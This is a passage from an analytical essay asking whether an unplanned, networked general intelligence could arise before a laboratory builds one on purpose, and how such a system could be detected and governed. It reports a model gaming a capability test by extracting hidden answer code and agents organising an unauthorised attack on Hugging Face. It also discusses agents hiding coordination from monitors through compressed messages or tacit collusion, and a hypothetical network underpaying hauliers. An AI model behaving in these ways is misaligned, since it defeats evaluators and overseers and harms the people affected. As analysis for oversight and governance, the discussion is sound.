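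Newer models' skills are even less accidental. Krakauer and colleagues mention instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow the instructions in a prompt, and complain that developers have trained their models "through endless benchmark targeting". When a developer trains a model to pass mathematics tests, the model's skill at mathematics is intended.

### By-products of sophistication

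Carlsmith considers how unplanned abilities might appear in future systems. He focuses on systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. His reasoning also applies to general intelligence, though that is not quite the same thing. He gives three reasons to expect the systems he describes: they would be useful, building them may be the most efficient way to automate other tasks, and they could appear as "byproducts of sophistication".

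A model trained only to predict text might start to plan internally because planning improves its predictions, and its designers might not be able to detect this. A system might also infer something strategically important from information that seemed harmless. Modules that interact in complicated ways might together behave like an agent, even though nobody designed them to.

Carlsmith gives this route less weight than the usefulness of planning. He would find it substantially reassuring if planning systems turned out not to be uniquely useful, even though planning could still arise as a by-product. He also notes that planning is more likely to arise unintentionally if it is very useful, since highly optimised systems would tend to acquire it. But companies would then also have good reason to build it deliberately. The same is true of general intelligence, so the conditions that make it likely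 to arise by accident also encourage people to build it on purpose.

Carlsmith's most detailed example of a modular system is one that automates a chief executive's long-term planning. One program could propose plans, another could predict what each would earn, a third could predict whether a panel of people would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth could divide the work. Together they would plan like an executive, though no single program would have that goal. Carlsmith stresses that this would not be an accident, because someone would have designed the system for that purpose.

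The furniture retailer could build a simple planner by accident. Suppose one of its programs forecasts the month's profit from a list of prices, and another generates price lists for the sales staff to choose from. An employee connects the two, so that the generator keeps trying new lists until the forecast profit stops rising. Together, the programs now search for the most profitable price list, which neither did before. The employee only wanted to save the sales staff an afternoon's work. Planning could plausibly arise unintentionally in this way, but these programs can plan only prices. Carlsmith also counts AlphaGo as a planner, although its model of the world covers only the Go board.

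A business might automate a great deal without getting any closer to general intelligence. Carlsmith warns against assuming that a machine needs an ability because people use it for the same task. Self-driving cars in 2021, for example, drove with little broad understanding of what was happening around them, though one might have expected them to need it.

However, commercial pressure could favour general systems more directly. Carlsmith suggests that there may not be enough data to train a separate program for most useful tasks. In that case, the most efficient approach could be to train a system to learn new tasks quickly, then adapt it to each job. A retailer might buy such a system just to sort its invoices, but the company that trained it would have been aiming at generality.

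### What ordinary business software lacks

Evolution and language-model training both have targets that depend on many different abilities. Almost anything an animal does can affect how many descendants it leaves, and almost any knowledge can help predict some piece of text. The retailer's stock program has a much narrower target, since knowledge of customs law would not help it count sofas.

The retailer as a whole does have a broad target, profit. A new customs rule, a bad forecast or a rude email can reduce it. But no learning process connects the company's profit to the inner workings of its programs. Ten years of quarterly results provide only 40 numbers to learn from, whereas one novel gives a language model about 100,000 words to predict. When profit falls, the figure doesn't show which program was at fault. A language model's training program can calculate whether raising or lowering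 each parameter would have made the correct word more probable, but it can't do the same for a rule that someone wrote by hand in a payroll program.

Natural selection had crude feedback too, because an animal's early death does not show which gene was responsible. Huge numbers of animals and a great deal of time compensated for this. Mutation could also change any part of an animal, and its offspring inherited the change. There are far fewer firms than insects, and firms do not reproduce.

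A business could give a model a broad target and train every part of it without trying to build AGI. Suppose a company sells office software to thousands of firms and wants to improve its sales forecasts. It might train one large model to predict the next entry in all those firms' records, including orders, complaints, emails and repair notes. If the model became generally intelligent, that would be a side effect of commercial pressure. Whether this happened would depend partly on what the records contained, since predicting next week's sofa orders requires much less understanding than predicting how a customs broker will answer an unusual letter. It would also depend on whether the company kept paying for a larger model after its forecasts were good enough.

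## Whether an unplanned general intelligence could arrive before a planned one

The main objection to the idea that unplanned general intelligence could come first is that people who know enough to make a program generally intelligent by mistake also know enough to do it on purpose, and those who are trying will probably succeed sooner. For example, a software company that trained one large model on thousands of firms' records to forecast sales might produce general intelligence without wanting it. But a laboratory that wanted it could train a similar model, and would have more reason than the company to keep enlarging it once the sales forecasts were good enough.

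### Accidents and deliberate searches

Many inventions worked before anyone understood them, but that does not refute the objection. Brewers deliberately made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. A laboratory could similarly build AGI on purpose without understanding how it thinks.

The discovery of phosphorus is a better counterexample. In 1669, the alchemist Hennig Brand boiled down a large amount of urine in the hope of making gold, and ended up with a substance that glowed in the dark. Having made it once by accident, he could then make it deliberately. The objection is right that people can usually repeat a lucky mistake on purpose, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the mistake comes first.

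Brand had no competitors, because nobody knew phosphorus existed. When people are already looking for something, they are the most likely to benefit from an accident. In the usual story, Charles Goodyear discovered how to stop rubber melting in hot weather when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a stove. He had worked on the problem for years, so he recognised what had happened, whereas someone else might have thrown the rubber away. AI laboratories are in a similar position, because they test their models for new abilities and can follow up a surprise with more money and computing power. If the furniture retailer's software began to solve unfamiliar problems, the staff might not investigate as long as the deliveries were arriving.

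A better reply to the objection is that perhaps nobody has all the relevant knowledge. The retailer's staff know why they linked prices to stock, and a haulier's staff know how their booking agent chooses lorries. If general intelligence depended on thousands of such links, no one could write them all down for a laboratory to copy. The network might also include things a laboratory can't easily get, such as private sales records and permission to spend a firm's money. But this matters only if such links are what AI needs to become general, which is doubtful because people made them just to save some typing.

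Someone might also use the knowledge for profit before anyone realised how much it could do. A trading firm has more reason than a furniture retailer to want a broad program, because it could make money from one that judged companies in any industry. It might build such a program without caring whether it counted as AGI. However strong its incentive, though, it would still need methods at least as good as the laboratories'.

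The objection is therefore about likelihood, and a simple model of a race shows what the likelihood depends on. Suppose the planned route succeeds at a constant rate *p* per year, the unplanned route at a constant rate *u*, and neither affects the other. The probability that the unplanned route succeeds first is

u / (u + p)

If *p* is 0.2 and *u* is 0.02, this is about 9 per cent. These rates are only illustrative, but under the formula the order depends on their ratio. Doubling both would bring general intelligence nearer and leave the 9 per cent unchanged. Doubling only the laboratories' rate would reduce it to about 5 per cent, and cutting their rate to a quarter of its original value would raise it to about 29 per cent.

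The laboratories might slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. A pause in developing new models would not stop firms from connecting the models they already had, so it would make an unplanned arrival more likely to come first. But the two routes are not really independent, because a pause would also deprive the network of better components, so *u* would probably fall along with *p*.

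### A survey about conscious machines

Experts disagree on a related question about consciousness rather than intelligence. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with expertise in fields such as AI, philosophy and forecasting for *Futures with Digital Minds*. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to estimate what proportion of the digital minds that exist ten years after the first will have been made by people who intended to create digital minds.

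The median answer among the 52 respondents was 37 per cent, and the mean was 43.6 per cent. The answers fell into three groups: one large group expected that few or no digital minds would be created intentionally, another expected that most or all would be, and a smaller group answered close to half. Neither the median nor the mean therefore describes a typical view.

Some participants reasoned that people will create digital minds deliberately once they understand how consciousness works, or that customers will want conscious companions. Others expected consciousness to be a by-product of systems built for other goals, and thought that developers might not notice they had produced it. Developers might also avoid creating conscious systems for ethical reasons, or see no point in it if such systems behave exactly like unconscious ones.

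This last reason does not apply to general intelligence, because general intelligence affects what a system can do and laboratories openly want it. Also, under the survey's wording, a laboratory that built an AGI on purpose would have created a digital mind unintentionally if the AGI turned out to be conscious and the laboratory had not been aiming at consciousness. The median of 37 per cent is therefore compatible with every AGI being built deliberately.

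The question also does not cover how the first digital mind will arise. If it arose by accident and a company then deliberately made 99 copies, people would have created 99 per cent of digital minds on purpose. Participants also had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

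### What single models can do

Tomašev and colleagues argued that a network might become general before any single model did, partly because single models were weak. They observed that a model could reason at PhD level on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one, and that most models could not handle software tasks longer than three hours. If single models had stayed at that level, a network might well have been the first system to cover all the gaps.

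The three-hour figure comes from work at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can do, where the length is the time a human expert needs. METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its success rate, which one can write as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. If *b* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon should succeed at one-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time.

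In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the best horizon would have reached about 3.3 hours by May 2026. That month, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours.

Part of the change came from better measurement. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, from about two and a quarter hours to about three and a half, although the model had not changed. A correction in March then reduced some recent estimates. But most of the growth came from new models. In January, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours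 for its successor, Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her prediction much too conservative.

The recent figures are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. When METR added Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

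Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has been in the harder range, so it is more impressive than the same number of doublings a few years earlier.

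### Breadth, judgement and everyday work

A long time horizon does not make a model general. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

METR's broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, but models lagged where the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the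 bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The lag is probably due to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Correct proofs and working code are easy to reward, but a good choice of research topic is much harder to reward because its value may not be clear for years.

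Models also perform worse on everyday work than their time horizons suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its own capabilities index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that models complete research tasks inside AI companies 80 per cent of the time only if the tasks would take a person no more than about nine minutes at Google or 16 at OpenAI, even after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of four hours.

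Some of this gap comes from how METR times people. Its contractors are skilled but new to the project, so an employee who knows the project would finish the same task sooner. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, but he finds that OpenAI's and Google's figures differ from estimates extrapolated from METR's data by factors of 33 and 41.

OpenAI's results for longer tasks are more favourable to the models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks of that length without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These figures put the task length at which agents succeed half the time somewhere near two to four hours for real research work. The old three-hour figure is therefore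 far out of date for METR's tasks, but may still be about right for ordinary work at an AI company.

Connecting models would not necessarily help with long tasks. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its long tasks are jobs such as repairing a complicated program, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A network of models can easily divide up a thousand separate problems but has much more trouble dividing up a repair like this, for the same reason that teams of agents did badly in Minecraft.

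A patchwork AGI can come first only if there is a period when the best models can understand requests and divide up the work but are not yet general by themselves. Before that period, no model can run the network. After it, a single model is general without the network, although the network may be cheaper. The models of late 2026 seem to be in this period, since they can do long programming jobs but still have trouble with judgement.

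The argument from cost is stronger, because firms may go on using cheap specialised agents for routine work even when a general model is available. This is a reason to expect large networks of such agents both before and after a laboratory builds AGI, but it has no bearing on which kind of system will become general first.

### What the laboratories are spending

Each planned attempt has far more money behind it. According to TechRadar, OpenAI estimated that the median researcher's spending on coding agents reached $2,400 a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000, many times the salary of the clerk whose typing the retailer wanted to eliminate. Researchers at the 90th percentile spent $23,000 a day.

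AI may also be speeding up the laboratories' work. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their findings in November. The Indian Express reports that they estimated Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the increase to help from AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

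Outsiders cannot check this properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, calling it proprietary. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far more than any measured speed-up in progress.

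Even if the speed-up is smaller than METR estimated, laboratories can also use models they have not released, as Anthropic did with the models that METR credited with speeding up its research. A network of ordinary firms can use only models that somebody has sold or given to them, so a laboratory will usually have a better model than any network outside it. The firms also help pay for that lead, since part of what the retailer spends on its agents goes to the laboratory that made the model.

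Some forecasters expect the planned route to succeed very soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, says an "intelligence explosion" seems likely to happen in 2027 after all. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Mother Jones notes that many premises of the most alarming forecasts are hotly contested, and that even most people who worry about extreme risks think those risks are a few years away. If the early forecasts are right, firms that need three years to reorganise will not be connected soon enough for an unplanned general intelligence to arrive first.

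### What would set the pace of the unplanned route

How quickly general intelligence could arise unplanned depends on both the quality of software and the cost of connecting it. Tomašev and colleagues think that if common standards bring that cost close to zero, "hyper-adoption" could follow, and the network could become complex faster than people can build safeguards.

The change could be rapid, as a simple model shows. Suppose a firm has many possible links between programs, with benefits spread evenly between nothing and £10,000, and makes every link worth more than it costs. If a link costs £9,000, the firm makes 10 per cent of them. If the cost falls to £1,000, it makes 90 per cent. A chain of four programs needs three links, so if the useful links are scattered at random, the share of chains the firm can run rises from 0.1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) to about 73 per cent. A ninefold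 increase in links therefore gives the firm more than 700 times as many usable chains.

We should therefore expect unplanned general intelligence sooner if connections become cheaper, and later if integration problems persist. The size of the effect depends on whether anything in the network can choose among the chains. If nothing can, the firm will have 700 times as many procedures but will be no better at identifying which one deals with a new customs rule.

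Even a useful technology can make a firm less productive at first. Tomašev and colleagues cite this pattern, the "productivity J-curve", which economists associate with electricity and information technology. Suppose the retailer's 100 employees sell £10 million of furniture a year, or £100,000 each. Ten of them stop selling to connect the software and rewrite the firm's procedures. If the other 90 sell as much as before, sales fall to £9 million, or £90,000 per employee. Two years later, the new system lets all 100 employees sell £12 million, or £120,000 each. On a graph, productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

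Reorganisation takes time, so any highly connected economy should arrive later than the technology first works. Disappointing productivity figures are only weak evidence that the network isn't growing, because one would expect them during the dip as well as if the software were no good. Checking whether firms are really reorganising should help tell these explanations apart. Most of the organisations in McKinsey's survey had not redesigned their workflows, so much of the dip may still lie ahead.

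A network could also become general gradually or suddenly. In the gradual case, agents acquire skills one at a time, and forecasters can measure the trend and extend it. In the sudden case, the agents already have the skills, and someone introduces an orchestrator that makes much better use of them. Suppose a job takes ten steps. An orchestrator that picks the right agent for each step 80 per cent of the time gets all ten right in about 11 per cent of jobs. If a new orchestrator is right 97 per cent of the time, that rises to about 74 per cent. The network now does most of the jobs it used to fail, although the agents are no better than before. Since an orchestrator is software, thousands of firms might install it in the same week.

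Tomašev and colleagues add that people might not have to install a new orchestrator by hand. For example, a firm's software might test new orchestrators every night and switch to whichever handled the previous day's orders most cheaply, without a manager deciding anything that day.

Forecasts should be less certain because a jump is possible. Unplanned general intelligence could come sooner than the trend suggests, and a lack of visible progress is less reassuring than it would be if growth had to be gradual. However, the orchestrator that causes the jump will probably depend on a new language model from one of the laboratories. If so, when the network jumps will largely depend on progress along the planned route, and the new model may be close to general without the network.

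### Joining models that were built to be general

General intelligence could also come from a mixture of the two routes, in which laboratories build models to be as general as possible and other people connect them in ways nobody planned. Unlike the retailer's original programs, these models can already handle unfamiliar requests, but the generality of the whole system would still be unintended.

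Joining systems could give models context they often lack. METR says that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten know-how and familiarity with a particular project. Its test tasks deliberately leave these out so that people and models start on equal terms. A firm's connected systems contain much of this information. An agent dealing with the new customs rule could look up the retailer's routes, its contracts with hauliers and the last three years of letters from its customs broker. A model that seemed mediocre when it knew nothing about the firm might do the job well with these records, and the people who connected them might have intended only to answer customers' complaints.

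Connecting systems is less likely to supply judgement. If no single model can design a useful test of AI, ten models working together may not be able to either, especially as teams of agents tend to persuade their best member to abandon the right answer. Access to a firm's records may help a little, for instance by showing which past decisions turned out badly, but much of what an experienced manager knows is not in any database.

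The mixed route could also move faster than the cost of integration suggests, because a firm pays most of that cost only once. If the retailer has already connected its records and tools to one model through a common standard, it can switch to a better one fairly easily. Every firm that has done the same gets the improvement too. An unplanned general intelligence of this kind would therefore be most likely to appear soon after the release of a strong new model.

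An unplanned general intelligence might also appear inside a laboratory before the release. Laboratories have the best models, large budgets and many agents running at once, and the Hugging Face incident showed that such agents can organise themselves without permission. If a group of agents became general in this way, a laboratory that was trying to build AGI would have got it from an arrangement nobody there had designed.

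In either place, the unplanned version would have to appear before the laboratory fixed the same weakness. Suppose a new model is generally intelligent except that it cannot remember last month's work. The laboratory plans to add memory to its next model, while customers attach their own databases to the current one. If one of these databases works well enough, that customer could have a generally intelligent system before the laboratory does. But customers would have very little time if the next model came as quickly as Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

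## What form it would take and how anyone would know

If a customer's database turned a nearly general model into a general one, the customer might not notice, because the system would look much the same as before. General intelligence would be even harder to recognise in a network spread across thousands of firms. The form of the system also affects whether anyone could switch it off.

### Four possible forms

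The simplest form is a single model with broader abilities than its makers wanted, such as one trained on thousands of firms' records to forecast sales. Its boundary is clear because it consists of a file of parameters and the computers that run it. Its memory is what it learned in training, plus any records it can read. Its makers trained it only to predict the next entry, though users could give it other goals through the text they feed it. The owner could switch it off by stopping the program. If customers had their own copies, the owner would have to stop every copy, and if the file were public, nobody could be sure of finding them all.

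A patchwork AGI would have a much vaguer boundary. Suppose the furniture retailer's agents book lorries through a haulier's agents, which send documents to a customs broker's. It makes more sense to include only the parts that the network needs for its hardest tasks than everything that exchanges messages, but then the boundary changes with the task. The network's memory is spread across its members' databases, so it may lose information when one firm deletes old files. Each agent has its own target, but the network as a whole may pursue a goal that none of the owners chose, much as the insurance company paid a claim that most of its committee would have refused.

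Nobody can shut down the whole network. The retailer can stop its own agent, but by then the haulier's agent may have asked a garage to prepare a lorry, and that work will continue. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to track every task an agent starts or delegates, so that they can stop all the tasks together. They also want a safe way to restart the work after a false alarm.

*AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) describes a third form, in which many copies of one model work together. Even a laboratory that trained only one AGI would have strong incentives to copy it, and the copies would do better research if they shared what they learned. The members of such a collective are already generally intelligent, unlike the retailer's programs or Drexler's services, so this form cannot show how generality might come from narrow parts. The group's abilities could still surprise people.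 Ngo points out that chimpanzees lost out to millions of humans whose culture made them cleverer together, rather than to any one clever human.

If one company runs all the copies, the boundary here is fairly clear, and the company could stop them all. Stopping one would achieve little, because another could take over its work. Changing their goals might be harder. A developer can retrain a single AGI on a new objective, but *AGIs as collectives* cites a difficulty with training a group. When one agent starts to learn a new skill, it may get in the others' way and lower the group's reward, so it learns to stop trying. Ngo expects a collective to pursue goals less single-mindedly than one equally intelligent AGI, since its members may have different goals. But competition among them could also push the group towards dangerous behaviour.

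Donald Hobson, in a comment on Ngo's post, doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many. One test he suggested was to imagine cutting every cable between two sets of computers and ask whether both sides would still pursue goals. Two halves of a collective of copies would. Cutting a patchwork AGI between its orchestrator and its specialists would leave the orchestrator able to plan but not act, and the specialists without instructions. By this test, a patchwork with many owners may be closer to a single system than a thousand copies belonging to one company.

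In the last form, people are part of the system. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect intelligence to grow "like a city" rather than as a single mind. One person might direct many agents, one AI might serve many people, and the same person might move between such groups several times a day. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and merge the results. They compare such systems to the one in which a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. In their view, the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

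Such a society has no fixed boundary, and its memory includes laws, archives and what people remember. Its goals are those of its members, who often disagree. People could shut down parts of it, but not all of it without stopping work they depend on. It is also the least surprising form, because a society with people in it already has general intelligence.

Evans and colleagues think that even a single model may be a kind of society. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate debates between different points of view while working on a problem, although the training rewarded only correct answers. Amplifying these conversations made the models more accurate. Simulating debate is a good example of an unplanned ability, but the debaters share one set of parameters and one off switch, so for control purposes they are still a single system.

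### Signs that a network has become general

A laboratory can give a single model a set of tests and see whether it passes. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival, and suggest looking for three signs:

- The network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone.
- These tasks cover enough kinds of thinking to count as general.
- Some of the agents form a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information.

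Suppose 300 software agents belonging to retailers, hauliers, warehouses and customs brokers arrange deliveries. When a lorry arrives late, the retailer and the haulier often disagree about who should pay, and their lawyers settle it. Then the agents begin to settle these disputes themselves, although nobody had asked for a system that could do this. A document reader finds the clause about delays, and a tracking agent finds that the lorry waited six hours at a port. A pricing agent works out a fair deduction, and a language model writes to both firms, which accept it.

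To check for the first sign, an investigator would have to give the same disputes to each agent alone. For a fair test, the language model should have the contract and the tracking records, because if it could settle a dispute with those, the other agents would only be supplying it with documents. It should also have as much computing as the whole group used. If it still fails because it misreads long contracts and cannot do the sums reliably, the network has an ability that no member has.

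The third sign is a matter of counting. For *n* agents with *L* links in regular use, the density of links is

density = 2L / (n(n − 1))

Suppose that 900 of the 44,850 possible pairs among the 300 agents exchange messages every week, a density of about 2 per cent. If 12 of the agents work on disputes and 60 of their 66 possible pairs exchange messages every week, the density within that group is 91 per cent. If this lasts for months, the 12 agents look like what Tomašev and colleagues call an "intelligence core".

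But the network fails on breadth. Settling a dispute takes reading, arithmetic and some reasoning, yet every case is about a late lorry. An investigator could test the network on a dispute over a shop lease, then on a rota for a hospital ward. The case for calling it general would be much stronger if it managed these and a wide range of other tasks, but even if it failed, it would be a useful new service for the firms.

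These signs fit the definition of AGI by breadth better than Chollet's, because a network could show them with a very large stock of fixed skills. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest measuring how often new collaborations between agents produce new kinds of ability, which is closer to Chollet's definition. A network that learned without engineers' help to settle disputes in April, plan around floods in May and train new drivers in June would be more worrying than one that had always done all three. Tomašev and colleagues add that the change may be continuous, so overseers may need to track how fast the network's abilities are growing as well as watch for a threshold.

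A stock exchange shows why all three signs are needed. It has long had the first, because it produces prices that no trader could work out alone, and the third, because some firms trade with one another so constantly that they form a dense, stable cluster. It lacks the second, because it can do nothing except price companies. A monitor that checked only the pattern of messages would raise a false alarm every trading day.

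The social network Moltbook could cause a different false alarm. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes an analysis by Zerhoudi and colleagues, which found that most of Moltbook's agents never returned to their own threads and that most comments had no argumentative connection to what they answered. Replies were also much less mutual than on any human platform. Anyone who only counted messages would see a busy society, even though lasting exchanges between the same agents were rare.

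The pattern can also hide a capable network. If one of the 12 agents that settle disputes were an orchestrator that wrote to the other 11, and those 11 never wrote to one another, only 11 of the 66 pairs would be in use. The density would fall from 91 to 17 per cent, although the group could do the same work. A detector would therefore have to look for busy hubs as well as dense clusters. Tomašev and colleagues note that existing methods for finding clusters come from the study of human social networks, whose members do not copy themselves or vanish and reappear, as agents can.

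Someone would also need to see the whole pattern. The retailer and the haulier each have records of only their own agents' messages, so neither can see that the same 12 agents are settling disputes for 40 other firms. The retailer's managers might notice only that their legal bill is smaller.

### Forecasts that look for a single system

Public forecasts could miss a patchwork AGI because of how they define AGI. An older version of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires "a single unified software system" that can pass four tests. The system must pass for a person in conversation, score at least 90 per cent on puzzles that require common sense to interpret a sentence, match the 75th percentile of students in a school mathematics exam, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*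 from less than 100 hours of play.

"Unified" means the system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it is doing in the game. Metaculus says the aim is to exclude a system "simply cobbled together" from parts that specialise in such tasks. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies a more demanding Metaculus question, also requires a single unified system.

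The rule is sensible, since without it a developer could pass by bundling four narrow programs together. But it could also exclude a network that could do almost anything a person can. It is hard to say whether a patchwork AGI would qualify. Its orchestrator might meet the requirement to explain itself by requesting a progress report from the game-playing agent and passing it on, but the network would still consist of specialised parts.

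The question's resolution criteria are a bigger obstacle. They require a direct demonstration, or a confident and credible statement by the system's developers that it can pass. Nobody developed the delivery network as a whole, so nobody can make that statement, and the firms that own its parts have no reason to enter it for a school mathematics exam. A forecast that AGI is ten years away is therefore compatible with a patchwork AGI arriving much sooner. A question that covered both kinds of AGI would set unfamiliar tasks and ignore how many parts the system had, but someone would still have to notice the network and test it.

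### Many agents and many owners

Laboratories mostly test one model at a time, which can miss what a group will do. For example, OpenAI's agents organised an attack on Hugging Face although they were supposed to work separately. Testing groups is much more work, because twenty agents can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups in total. A laboratory also cannot know which other firms' agents its customers will connect to its model. Tests before release are still useful, but someone also has to monitor the agents once they are working together.

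Responsibility is just as hard to assign. Suppose the delivery network learns that small hauliers rarely contest a deduction, and begins to underpay them. The document reader found the right clause, the tracking agent reported the right times, and the language model wrote polite letters. The pricing agent chose the deductions, but it learned to do so from the other agents' reports of which offers were accepted. Each firm could truthfully say it had not told its agent to cheat anyone. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands".

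They think the law already has a way to deal with it, since a court can hold a company liable without deciding which employee was at fault. But a company has a registered name, an address and assets. The delivery network has none of these, and its membership may change before the case comes to court. A law would first have to specify which agents belonged to the group and who would pay for what it did.

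### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in a controlled market, with four layers of protection: the rules of the market, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. Each layer is meant to catch some of what the others miss.

To enter the market, each agent would need an identity that nobody can forge, tied to the legal identity of its owner. Any agent it created would be tied to that owner too, so the owner could not escape blame by having one agent create another. Each agent would also register a role that limits what it can do. A document reader, for example, could open contracts but not make payments.

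Before taking on a risky job, the agent would deposit money, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. A permanent log would record important decisions. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry would break every later link in the chain. In the case of the underpaid hauliers, an investigator could check the log to see when the deductions started to grow and what information the pricing agent had received.

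Other rules would charge agents for harming the rest of the market. If an agent fills a shared database with near-duplicates, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate. Agents could therefore pay a high fee to add an entry that is 95 per cent redundant and a low fee to add one that is new and verifiable. Small taxes on messages could discourage agents from sending thousands of offers to wear down the other side.

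If activity rose suddenly, automatic "circuit breakers" would slow it down, first by raising charges or limiting the busiest agents and, in the worst case, by pausing everything inessential. The market would also have internal barriers, so an agent that runs code could contact an agent that holds data only through a monitored gateway. This could stop a patchwork AGI from forming unnoticed, because a general system would probably need both kinds of agent.

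On top of these rules, human overseers from several independent bodies would investigate incidents and intervene, using software to help them follow the traffic. Insurers could charge more for dangerous agents or refuse to cover them, and regulators could stop any group of agents from accumulating too much computing power.

Evans and colleagues also want institutions rather than better-behaved individuals. They compare these institutions to a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge and lawyer are well defined, whoever fills them. Governments would have their own AI systems to check those of companies and of other branches of government. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, works out a separation of powers in more detail, with different parts of a system setting the rules, doing the work and judging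 the results. It is a working paper from a blockchain project and illustrates the scheme only with a case study on paper, so it is evidence that such institutions can be designed but not that they would work.

### Whether a network would be easier to govern

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might be a "more governable substrate" than a single AGI. Nobody can yet read a large model's parameters and reliably tell what it is planning. But overseers can regulate a network somewhat like a market, by recording the messages between agents, limiting what each may do and cutting the connection between two of them.

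But messages are useful only if people can understand them. *AGIs as collectives* makes a similar case for groups of copies, which would need some standard language, and suggests that limiting how much the copies can send might make their messages easier to interpret. Hobson replied that a tight limit would encourage them to compress their messages, and well-compressed data looks like noise to anyone without the key. Agents might also coordinate without sending messages, in which case there would be no suspicious message to find or connection to cut. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by observing the market.

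The larger difficulty is that the argument applies to a designed market, whereas an unplanned general intelligence would probably arise from connections nobody had planned or registered. For example, a clerk who links the stock system to the price list to save typing will not apply for a certificate first. The proposal would make networks easier to govern if firms moved their agents into the controlled market, but overseers would know least about the agents that stayed outside.

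Firms would have reasons to stay outside. If safety checks raise the price of a delivery plan from £2.00 to £2.30, a retailer that cannot tell a checked plan from an unchecked one will buy the cheaper one, and safe agents will lose business. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful suppliers charge more, but admit that it is often hard to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance. Isolation costs money too. The retailer wants its agents to hire real lorries, and any channel that allows this could also let a dangerous system out.

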